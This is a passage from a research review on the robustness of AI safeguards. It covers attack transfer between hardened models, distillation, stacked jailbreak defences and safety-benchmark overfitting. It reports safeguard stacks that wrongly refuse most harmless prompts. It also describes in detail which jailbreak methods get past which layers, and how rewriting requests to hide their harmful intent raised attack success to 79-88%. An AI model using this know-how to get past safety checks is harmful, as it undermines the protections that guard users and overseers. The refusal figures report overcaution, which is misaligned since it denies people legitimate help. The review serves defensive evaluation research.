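Hardening helped against attacks made using standard models, but hardened models did worse than standard ones against attacks made using other hardened models. Stronger attacks alone can't explain this, because they should have done the most damage to the standard models. Hardened models' lower accuracy on unaltered pictures can't explain it either. Most of them labelled between 57% and 69% of those pictures correctly, so they kept about a fifth of their correct answers under attack, while standard models kept more than a quarter.

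Awad and colleagues think hardened models learn to rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture. In one example, a hardened model relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disturbs the ostrich's shape could work on every model that recognises ostriches by their shape. This explanation is plausible, but they support it with example pictures and don't measure it across all the models.

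A bigger problem is that Awad and colleagues hardened their models with ε = 2 but used transfer attacks with ε = 16. The hardened models had already lost 70% to 89% of their correct answers under direct attacks with ε = 4, so they can have had little protection left at 16. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also object to such large attacks in general, because a big enough change can spoil a picture for any model, whether or not the models share a weakness.

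Their results at ε = 16 reverse the order in the top row of the table. Attacks designed against one hardened classifier worked 73% of the time on three standard classifiers and 36% on hardened classifiers with the same three architectures. The hardened models in this study were much harder to fool, since direct attacks with ε = 4 succeeded on only 14% to 42% of pictures. The backfiring that Awad and colleagues found may therefore be limited to lightly hardened models facing large changes.

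### What remains under stricter tests

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues used ε = 4 and only pictures that every system had labelled correctly before the attack. Attacks made on one hardened classifier worked on another 5.8% of the time on average. This rate is low, but it is about twice the 2.8% rate between standard classifiers, which are far easier to break directly. Among hardened models, transferred attacks worked between a tenth and a third as often as direct attacks on the same target, compared with about 3% as often among standard models.

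Attacks transferred more often between models with the same defence than between models with the same architecture. Attacks made on a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, worked on the hardened version only 0.4% of the time. Attacks made on hardened models with other architectures worked on it about 7% of the time.

The pattern was clearer in vision-language models. Wang and colleagues took one system that answers questions about pictures and changed only its vision part, using either the standard CLIP model or one of three hardened versions of it. Direct attacks on the hardened versions succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time, but attacks made on one hardened version worked on another 6% to 12% of the time. Attacks made on standard CLIP worked on the hardened versions less than 1% of the time, so their shared origin in CLIP can't fully explain why they fail together.

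The highest rates came from a different defence. A purifier cleans a picture before the classifier sees it, by blurring it, compressing it or having an image-generating model redraw it. Wang and colleagues put eight purifiers in front of the same standard classifier. Attacks that took no account of purifiers succeeded 5% to 33% of the time, or 16% on average. Attacks made using a ninth purifier succeeded against the eight 58% to 96% of the time, or 79% on average. (The study's headline figure of 80.4% includes the classifier without any purifier.)

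Some defenders switch between purifiers at random so that an attacker can't know which one is running. If they picked each of these eight with equal probability, the same attack would still succeed about 79% of the time.

However, all eight purifiers protected the same classifier, and the attack worked 88% of the time on that classifier alone, so some of the transfer probably comes from this shared part. Wang and colleagues reply that the shared classifier can't fully explain the transfer, because attacks made using simple blurring filters worked only 7% to 16% of the time on four of the five purifiers that redraw the picture. So the choice of purifier clearly matters. But the experiment fits a company that puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier, and it doesn't show how well the attack would work if the classifier were different too.

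To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues mapped where each system is sensitive. A classifier's map shows whether a small change at each point in a picture would push the model towards a wrong answer, and the direction of that change. The maps of standard classifiers barely overlapped, but those of hardened classifiers overlapped consistently. Hardened classifiers are insensitive to changes in much of the picture, and the places where changes still matter tend to be the same across models. The purifiers' maps, which show how much of a disturbance remains after cleaning, also overlapped.

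This evidence is more systematic than the ostrich example, but it only shows an association between overlap and transfer in a small number of systems. A stronger test would be to harden models so that they are sensitive in different places and check whether transfer falls. Wang and colleagues recommend designing defences this way but didn't run the experiment. They also studied only one family of defences at a time, so their results don't show whether an attack on a hardened classifier would get past a purifier.

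### Weaknesses passed on by distillation

Models can also become alike by learning from the same larger model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* measures this with a quantity it calls systemic adversarial robustness (SAR):

SAR = (fewest distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models) / (number of models)

Suppose one attack breaks six models in a pool of ten, a second breaks three of the others and a third breaks the last one. If no two attacks can break all ten, SAR is 0.3 for breaking all ten and 0.2 for breaking nine. For breaking all ten, SAR would be 0.1 if a single attack broke every model, and 1 if each model needed its own attack. Testing each model separately could give the same result for all these pools, because every model in them can be broken by some attack.

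Finding the smallest number of attacks that breaks every model in a pool is impractical for large models. The researchers instead looked for the attack that broke the most models, removed those models from the pool and repeated the search on the rest. If each search found the best available attack, the count for a pool of eight would be at most about three times the true minimum. But a search can miss attacks, and the size of the resulting error is unknown, so the counts are estimates that depend on how good the search is.

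The first distillation experiment used 20 small classifiers of varied design that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers trained all of them further on 240,000 digits labelled by one teacher model. After this training, it took substantially fewer attacks to break 85% of the pool, while the success rate against individual models barely changed. This is the study's clearest sign of shared weaknesses, although the task was very simple.

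They then fine-tuned pools of open language models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed per harmful request to break every model in the pool.

| Pool | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
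| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The counts fell at every step, but unevenly. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning accounted for most of the drop in the larger pool, and Claude's for most of it in the smaller one. The six models began as base models without safety training, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when a developer distils into a model that already refuses harmful requests.

In a third pool of ten smaller models, SAR for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness (the share of attacks a model resists) fell by 5.3%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that SAR measures a risk that individual tests miss. But SAR can fall faster than individual robustness even if the models fail independently. Suppose each new attack has a 25% chance of breaking each model. It then takes about 6.6 attacks to break 85% of a large pool. If individual robustness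 falls by 5.3%, from 75% to 71%, it takes about 5.5 attacks, or 16% fewer. The 15.0% fall in SAR could therefore come entirely from each model becoming slightly weaker.

The study reports no comparison pool trained for as long on material without a common teacher. Such a pool matters because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the teacher is safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make three open models safer by training them on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. Unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. The rise for Llama 3 8B, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was too small to distinguish from chance.

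Copying the teacher's mistakes can't account for most of the damage to Gemma, because the teacher made so few on the same test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the students lost some of their earlier safety training. They also blame borderline refusals, about a third of o1-mini's total, in which it discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply declining. When the team removed these from the training data, the damage shrank, and two of the models ended up safer than they had started.

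The experiment by Angell and colleagues described earlier gives better evidence that the students grow more like their teacher, because attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation. Together with the digit classifier results, this makes inherited weaknesses likely. But the figures for language models don't separate inheritance from the general effects of fine-tuning.

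### From image models to refusal training and guard models

Refusal training, like robustness training, uses successful attacks to train the model. Developers collect jailbreaks and train the model to decline them, but they usually work from a fixed collection, while robustness training generates new attacks as the model learns. Text also has no natural budget for how much an attack may change, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The image results are therefore a reason to check whether models with the same refusal training share their remaining gaps, but we can't use them to predict how large the effect would be.

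Guard models differ more from the defences that Wang and colleagues studied, because they detect harmful content instead of trying to answer correctly despite an attack. Wang and colleagues left out detectors, which they regard as ordinary classifiers with two possible answers and don't expect to share weaknesses in the same way.

The one direct measurement of attack transfer between guards is consistent with them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures so that four guard models, which check pictures together with text, would flag them as unsafe. The attacks worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they were made for and only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the others. So an altered holiday photo that one of these guards blocks would probably get through an application that uses a different one.

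That is a strong result for different guards, but it covers only attacks through pictures, which also transferred poorly between vision-language models in the work described earlier. Text attacks may transfer more easily. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts developed using the open model Llama 3.1 8B got past several text guards about 82% of the time on average. That average doesn't show how many prompts got past all the guards at once, or how many would have done so without any attack. But the prompts were developed on a language model, not a guard, so they can't have depended on one guard's quirks.

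Detectors and hardened models are also less distinct in practice than in Wang and colleagues' account. WildGuard is a detector, but its developers trained it on disguised harmful requests, and it resisted far more attacks than the other four guards in the comparison by Kang and colleagues. If other developers train their guards on the same disguised requests, those guards may improve against known tricks but share weaknesses to new ones. No published study appears to have compared guards hardened on the same attacks with guards hardened on different ones.

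## Whether stacked safeguards fail independently

Layering safeguards can limit the damage from a weakness that many models share, because another safeguard may catch the attacks that exploit it. A filter looks for strange text, a guard model classifies a message by its meaning, and a probe checks the language model's activations. Because these methods differ so much, they should miss different attacks.

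*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* applies the Swiss cheese model from accident research to stacked safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The paper compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the stack fails 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single safeguard.

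Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the security literature recommends stacking safeguards, but they found no measurements in it of whether any pair of safeguards around a language model fails on different inputs. Their August 2026 study measured this for seven.

### Seven safeguards and two attacks

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because overlap between failures cannot be measured when there are hardly any. They ran two kinds of automated attack, both of which adapted to the safeguard they faced. The search attack generated and refined versions of each prompt, typically about 720 per request. The rewriting attack used a second language model to read the target's replies and reword the request, typically making 24 attempts. Each attack ran three times on the same 100 harmful requests.

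| Safeguard | How it works | Success of search attack | Success of rewriting attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | Flags odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
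| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a standing instruction that makes refusals likelier | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the search attack's success rate. The aggregator reduced it slightly, and the other five left it within the margin of error for the unprotected model. One of those five, the likelihood filter, blocked all 100 prompts that contained an automatically generated string of odd characters, a kind of attack prominent in 2023, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the search attack.

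### Three ways to measure joint failure

Two safeguards can fail together in different senses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people often confuse them.

Request overlap measures whether the same harmful requests get past both safeguards when someone attacks each one separately. Suppose an attacker wants a phishing email. One wording gets the request past the filter, and a different wording gets it past the guard. Request overlap counts this as a joint failure, even though each safeguard might have caught the wording that got past the other.

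Prompt overlap asks whether one and the same prompt gets past both. This is what the joint miss rate formula describes.

The third measure is the attack success rate against the whole stack. Neither kind of overlap determines this rate, because an attacker who faces all the layers will look for an attack that gets past all of them.

### The same requests keep getting through

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much request overlap the attack produces by itself, so that they could judge whether a given overlap is high. They ran the search attack three times on the unprotected model and compared the lists of requests that succeeded. The pairwise correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, which average 0.620. No safeguard was involved, so this agreement comes from the attack, the requests and the grader. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore be expected to show a correlation of about 0.62.

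The 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Five were above 0.620, the level the attack reaches on its own, but by at most 0.026. The three runs on the unprotected model differed from one another by up to 0.094, so no pair was clearly above that level. The result held when a person relabelled the answers that were hardest for the grader to judge.

Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others. The correction for difficulty described earlier reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation under a second statistical method.

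These results don't show that the safeguards fail independently. The raw correlations are high, and most requests that get past one safeguard also get past the others. But the study gives no reason to attribute this to particular combinations of mechanisms. The two probes, for example, read the same model and were trained on the same data, so they should have been the most likely pair to miss the same requests. Their correlation was the highest, but only by a small margin.

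Five of the six safeguards in these pairs barely changed the attack's success, and safeguards that change nothing will produce roughly the same correlation as the unprotected model, whatever mechanism they use. The experiment therefore gives little evidence on whether two safeguards that both work would fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only where defences are weak.

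Practically every request that got past the guard model also got past the likelihood filter, although the measured correlation between the two was only 0.110. The guard let through just 3% of requests and the filter 72%, and with rates that far apart the correlation cannot exceed about 0.11. The guard's low correlations with the other safeguards, which range from 0.014 to 0.110, therefore do not by themselves show diversity.

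### When every layer sees the same prompt

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one round of searches, 100 for each safeguard and 100 for the unprotected model, and gave all of them to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. Their correlation with each other was exactly 1 only because both passed every prompt to the same model and got the same answers, so it doesn't suggest a serious shared flaw as it normally would.

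Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own answer to at least 770 of the 800 prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any test of this kind, because otherwise two safeguards that have no effect appear to share a weakness.

The same caution applies to attack transfer. With the guard excluded, prompts developed against one safeguard succeeded about 72% of the time on that safeguard and 70% on the others. These similar rates may not show that attacks adapted to one defence transfer to others, because the remaining safeguards provided little defence to adapt to.

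### Attacking the whole stack

The strongest evidence about layering comes from attacks on the whole stack. The search attack succeeded on 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%) against all seven safeguards and 9 of 300 (3.0%) against the guard model alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. To see what the other layers contributed, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard and attacked the remaining six.

| Six safeguards without the guard | Attack success rate |
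|---|---|
| If all six failed independently | About 14% |
| Predicted from the requests that beat all six separately | 47% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| No safeguard | 74% |

The first row multiplies the six separate attack success rates, which predicts that the stack would stop six attacks in seven. The stack actually stopped fewer than half, about seven percentage points more than the best layer alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs of safeguards, and none of the pairs did better than its stronger member.

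The prediction of 47% was too optimistic even though it allows for overlap, and the gap appeared in all three runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance variation in the attack's search probably explains part of it. Two runs of the attack on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, but with a correlation of 0.62 between the runs, both would succeed on only about 67%. Predicting the unprotected model's failure rate from the requests that succeeded in both runs would therefore give a figure seven points too low, even with no layers to interact. The four pairs had gaps of seven to nine points. Whatever the cause, testing the layers separately made the stack look safer than it was.

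Adding layers also increases false refusals. The assembled seven-layer stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts matched to the harmful requests. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of these prompts. If their refusals had been independent, that number would have been 81, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless prompts. This overlap is an advantage because it reduces the total number of harmless prompts refused.

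Combining the safeguards cancelled that advantage. The stack refused all 60 of those prompts and 23 more that no safeguard had refused by itself. The priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model reads and writes, and together they produced refusals that neither caused alone. The stack refused 398 of the 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

The full stack refused 57 more of every 100 harmless prompts than the guard model alone and gave no measurable extra protection. A real product would refuse fewer harmless requests in ordinary traffic, and a sensible developer would drop several of these layers. But each layer's extra refusals of harmless prompts were much easier to detect than the protection it added.

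### A different attack, a different best safeguard

The rewriting attack changed the ranking. The guard model let through 19% of the rewriting attacks, compared with 3% of the search attacks, even though the rewriting attack made only one-thirtieth as many attempts. The guard could apparently still detect the search attack's recombined prompts as jailbreaks, but it could miss a reworded request that looked harmless.

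Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still stopped 81% of rewriting attacks, but the unprotected model withstood 78%. The guard may have blocked some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, because the attacker adapted to it and the two figures come from different prompts. But the figures show that its apparent strength against one attack was a poor guide to its strength against another.

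The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, had no effect on the search attack but cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 22% to 7%. This is the study's best support for layering, because each of these two safeguards worked well against the attack that the other handled poorly. It is also a reason to doubt any single figure for how diverse a stack is, since a company that tested only the search attack would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt.

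### A stronger model and the study's limits

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another 2023 model of the same size but with stronger refusal training. Even without any safeguard, the search attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests. Correlations between the three runs on the unprotected model then varied too much, from 0.171 to 0.504, to give a usable baseline. Difficulty accounted for 34% of the overlap instead of 71%.

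The assembled stack gave similar results, however. Without the guard, six layers let through 6.3% of attacks, more than the predicted 1.3% and the 5.3% that got past the best single safeguard. All seven layers together stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Even without safeguards, the model refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench sample.

A block rate can be misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts on this model, but attack success hardly changed because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

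These are small, old models, and all 100 requests were single messages. Large current models may behave differently, and attacks spread over a long conversation may too. The stack had only one guard model, so the study doesn't show how two guards from different developers would perform together.

### Fixed rules beside language models

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) comes closer to that question, though it tested checks on AI agents' actions rather than filters for harmful text. It used 1,119 labelled actions, such as commands to delete files or move credentials, of which 560 should have been blocked. The checks were 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and four language models acting as judges. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

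| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The paper turns such results into a number of equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent checks of the same average quality that would miss as much as the real pair does. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product), then:

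equivalent layers = ln P / ln g

For the two judges in the table, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, it is about 2.1. Across all pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Three of the judges came from one vendor and the fourth from another. A judge from a third vendor showed the same pattern.

A check's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added to the other checks. Adding rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges would have caught all of the additional dangerous actions these rules caught.

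Fixed rules have an advantage because they don't learn from data and so can't learn a judge's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same argument for software testing, but only for the kinds of fault that the rules cover. The developers had used some of the 560 actions to write or extend the rules, and the rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they did not target. On another set, where each check missed most of the dangerous actions, the pairs that included the rules came only about halfway to independence. An attacker who knows the rules could also write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's token-anomaly check also used no learned judgment, and it caught none of the fluent attacks.

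The cause of the judges' overlap is uncertain, as it was in the jailbreak study. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

### What happens when programs vote

Research on code offers larger samples of different models doing the same task. N-version programming runs separately written programs side by side and uses the answer most of them give. Knight and Leveson's classic 1986 experiment on it used 27 programs written by different people.

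*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated that experiment with AI coding agents from several companies in place of programmers. The agents wrote the same program, which decides whether radar readings justify launching an interceptor. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed an entrance test and were run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

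Pairs of programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 81 of the 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Most of the faulty programs reflected the same misunderstanding of the specification. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

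Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, since one program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting did not eliminate the shared mistake, because a group fails whenever two of its three members make it. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, nearly all of the 429 on which programs had failed together.

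Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting among solutions improves correctness. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models in five languages. A single solution that passed a basic check was fully correct 88% of the time on average, and a vote among five was correct 91% of the time. That is 44% of the gain expected if solutions failed independently, which implies that a vote among five independent solutions would have been correct roughly 95% of the time. Groups of three achieved 43%.

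Mixing models helped more than anything else the researchers varied. Groups of five from a single model achieved 24% of the possible gain, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Using different programming languages helped less, and giving the models different instructions hardly helped at all. The stronger models also tended to fail in more distinctive ways, the opposite of the financial markets result described earlier, so it is unsettled whether better models are more alike.

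No mixture beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, was correct 97% of the time, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest model alone before using a group. This is compatible with Ron and colleagues' more favourable verdict, since 27 of their 48 programs never failed and no vote could have improved on them. Voting is mainly useful when it isn't clear beforehand which programs are flawless.

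There are two reasons not to apply the 44% to safeguards. First, Nogueira and colleagues treated all tests of one kind as equally hard, so their figure mixes the effect of shared flaws with the effect of some tests being harder for every program. Second, three programs that vote need two correct answers, whereas one layer that flags a message is usually enough to stop it. A stack of safeguards can therefore gain from a single unusual member that would be outvoted in the other system.

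Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same mistake about how the input was laid out. Two safeguards that miss different prompts in a test could similarly share a flaw, which a new set of prompts would expose in both.

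## Overfitting to a few public safety benchmarks

A small group of benchmarks dominates public safety testing, and a new set of prompts can expose a shared flaw only if it differs from the prompts developers already test on. A model or guard is overfitted to a benchmark when it scores higher on it than on new material of the kind it will handle in use. If many developers overfit to the same benchmark, their scores will all be too high for the same reason, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

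### How concentrated the testing is

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviews 144 open datasets from June 2018 to December 2024 for testing or improving the safety of language models. It also examines the safety results that developers reported for the 29 model releases behind the top 50 places on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported no safety results for 13 of these releases. For the other 16, they used only 14 open datasets, six of them just once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, was used for eight releases, and BBQ, a test of social bias, for six. No other dataset was used for more than three.

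The five most common datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the 144 datasets appeared in 2023 or later. Röttger and colleagues point out that two of the five consist of sentences for a model to finish, which is not how people use a chatbot.

But developers' testing was also quite varied. Eleven of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on the developer's private data. Röttger and colleagues also found that 17 of the 26 safety datasets in nine popular benchmark collections appeared in only one collection. They complain that developers' choices are too idiosyncratic and want more standardisation. The count of releases dates from July 2024, and developers may have changed what they report since then.

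The concentration is clearer in jailbreak research. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or the main benchmarks derived from them, though a paper can cite a benchmark without using it. The derived benchmarks include JailbreakBench, the source of the 100 harmful requests in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of stacked safeguards, and StrongREJECT, which takes 25 of its 313 items directly from AdvBench. Röttger and colleagues found that reuse grew across datasets, with 34 of the 59 published in 2024 taking some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before.

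### What AdvBench and HarmBench contain

AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 with their work on attack transfer. HarmBench followed in 2024, and its standard version has 200 requests.

Golchin and Wetter, who work for the data-labelling company Labelbox, used embeddings to find near-duplicate requests. When they removed duplicates, defined as requests with a similarity above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match), AdvBench shrank from 520 items to 207, while HarmBench kept all 200. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's items were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. Many of the requests also state their bad intent openly, using phrases few real criminals would type, such as "without getting caught".

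A model that refuses one of these near-copies will probably refuse the others and get credit for each. If it treats all copies alike, a score on AdvBench is only as precise as a score on 207 independent items, and its margin of error is about 1.6 times that of a score on 520. Random samples of AdvBench have the same problem, because several of their items may be the same request.

### Three ways a score can mislead

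A benchmark score can be too high when test items have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training examples from many public sources, some of which contain the benchmark.

A score can also be misleadingly high because the training examples imitate the benchmark. Suppose a developer trains a guard on thousands of new requests that are as openly malicious as AdvBench's. No test item has leaked, but the guard may have learned to recognise the phrasing more than the harm.

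Finally, developers select whatever scores well. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a guard, each with a true miss rate of 10% on harmful prompts. On a test of 200 prompts, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about two percentage points, and the best-scoring version will appear to miss only 6.7% on average. A developer who releases that version and publishes its score will understate the misses by a third, even without cheating. With 2,000 prompts, the best-scoring version would still appear to miss about 9%. Versions of one guard tend to make the same mistakes, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

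Companies that use the same benchmark to select a guard can also end up with the same guard. If ten companies choose among ten equally good guards and each uses its own test, chance will lead them to different guards. If they all use the same 200 prompts, they will all choose the guard that happens to score highest on those prompts.

A gap in a shared benchmark also distorts every developer's score in the same direction, as in the earlier example of ten companies that all chose their guard with an English benchmark. Averaging those companies' scores would remove none of this error. Private tests have gaps too, but the gaps differ, so one developer may find what another has overlooked.

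AdvBench and HarmBench also leave out long conversations. They consist of single requests, but a model that refuses a first request can still give in later if the attacker persists. In 2026, researchers at Cisco tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, among others, in conversations of several messages and found that none resisted completely, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cisco, which sells security products, concluded that single-prompt tests understate the risk. The article gives no success rates, so the size of the difference is unclear.

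### Test items in the training data

Outsiders can rarely check for leaks, because developers seldom publish everything they trained on. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) checked their own guard for leaks. The guard is a small model for Russian and English, trained on about 464,000 examples. They counted a test item as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly or shared most of its short word sequences with one. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections, 21.3% for the prompts in Aegis 2.0's test set, 10.0% for the attacks in a benchmark called S-Eval and 3.2% for ToxicChat.

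These figures are high given that Oblakov and colleagues tried to avoid overlap. They compared new training examples with the Aegis 2.0 test set while building their dataset, but a fifth of the test prompts still overlapped with it. The real overlap may be larger because the scan misses translations. It found only 0.07% overlap for an English test set that contains the same prompt injections as the Russian one.

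But the leaks hardly changed the guard's results. When Oblakov and colleagues removed 199 exact copies from the Aegis 2.0 test, the guard's F1 rose from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and under their strictest rule it fell to 0.809. When they dropped the whole S-Eval category that contained the overlap, the share of attacks the guard caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. The Russian set can't be used to tell whether the leaks mattered, because the guard missed only four of its 4,417 attacks.

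Leaked items may therefore do little damage, at least with a small guard that went through its training data only twice. But removing the copies leaves test items that the same people wrote in the same style, so the experiment can detect memorised answers but not whether a guard has learned to recognise a benchmark's phrasing.

Oblakov and colleagues also set aside 156 Russian conversations and didn't test on them until the guard was final. The guard wrongly flagged 56.3% of the safe replies in that set, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% in two sets that had influenced decisions during development. This looks like overfitting through selection, but the reserved set was also unusual. It had only 71 safe replies, all of them role-play answers to attempted attacks. The guard also caught 91% of the attacks themselves, more than on either of the other sets. Oblakov and colleagues suspect that the odd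 style of the replies caused the false alarms.

The guard gained a smaller advantage from its developers' own tests in the overall ranking. It came third of 35 across 19 groups of tests, and fifth without the three groups its developers wrote.

### What happens without the telltale wording

Golchin and Wetter tested how much models rely on openly harmful wording to recognise harmful requests. They had a language model rewrite each request without the wording that makes bad intent obvious, then gave both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Kimi K2. The average attack success rate across the ten models was a few per cent for the original requests and between 79% and 88% for the rewritten ones. Newer models have since replaced most of the ten.

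| Benchmark | Requests used | Success with original wording | Success after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Golchin and Wetter developed the method using only AdvBench and HarmBench, so the StrongREJECT result shows that it also works on requests they hadn't used to design it.

The original HarmBench scores were also a poor guide for companies choosing a model that would resist requests rewritten to hide their purpose. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked safest at first, with attack success rates of 0.5% each, but after the rewriting they had the two highest rates, 89% and 83%. Grok 4 had looked much worse, at 36%, but its rate rose to 80%, lower than either.

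Rewriting the requests may have changed their meaning. If it turned a question about fraud into a harmless one, a full answer would not be a safety failure. Golchin and Wetter tried to rule this out by counting an attack as successful only if the answer served the original harmful purpose and was usable in practice. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and rated the answers, so if it misunderstood a request, it could make the same mistake twice. They compared its ratings with people's, but a more direct check would be to have people compare each rewritten request with the original, without seeing any answer.

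This objection could explain at most part of the effect. Even if half of the successful attacks on AdvBench had drifted too far from the original to count, the success rate would still be about 44%, 11 times the original figure.

It is less certain that removing the openly harmful words caused the rise. Rewriting a request changes more than those words, and a skilled rewrite might get past a model's refusal training even if it kept them. Researchers could test this by rewriting the requests just as heavily while keeping the harmful words, but the published results don't include this comparison.

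Some of the rewritten requests' successes may reflect a reasonable policy towards ambiguous questions. A model sees only the message, and if it contains no sign of bad intent, a security engineer or a novelist might reasonably send the same one. Refusing all such messages would produce many false refusals. The successes therefore don't show that models overlook visible warning signs. This objection still supports the criticism of the benchmarks, because a 4% success rate on AdvBench measures how models treat people who announce a crime and is weak evidence of how they treat people who conceal one.

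Golchin and Wetter go further and suggest that companies' private tests and safety training probably depend on the same telltale words, because a method based on public datasets worked on models from many developers whose own tests had found the models reasonably safe. They may be right, but as with attack transfer, a strong attack can break many models that have nothing in common. Without access to the companies' data, nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from shared benchmarks.

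### Guards on prompts written for the test

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Accuracy fell most for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. It fell least for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, by 6.5 points.

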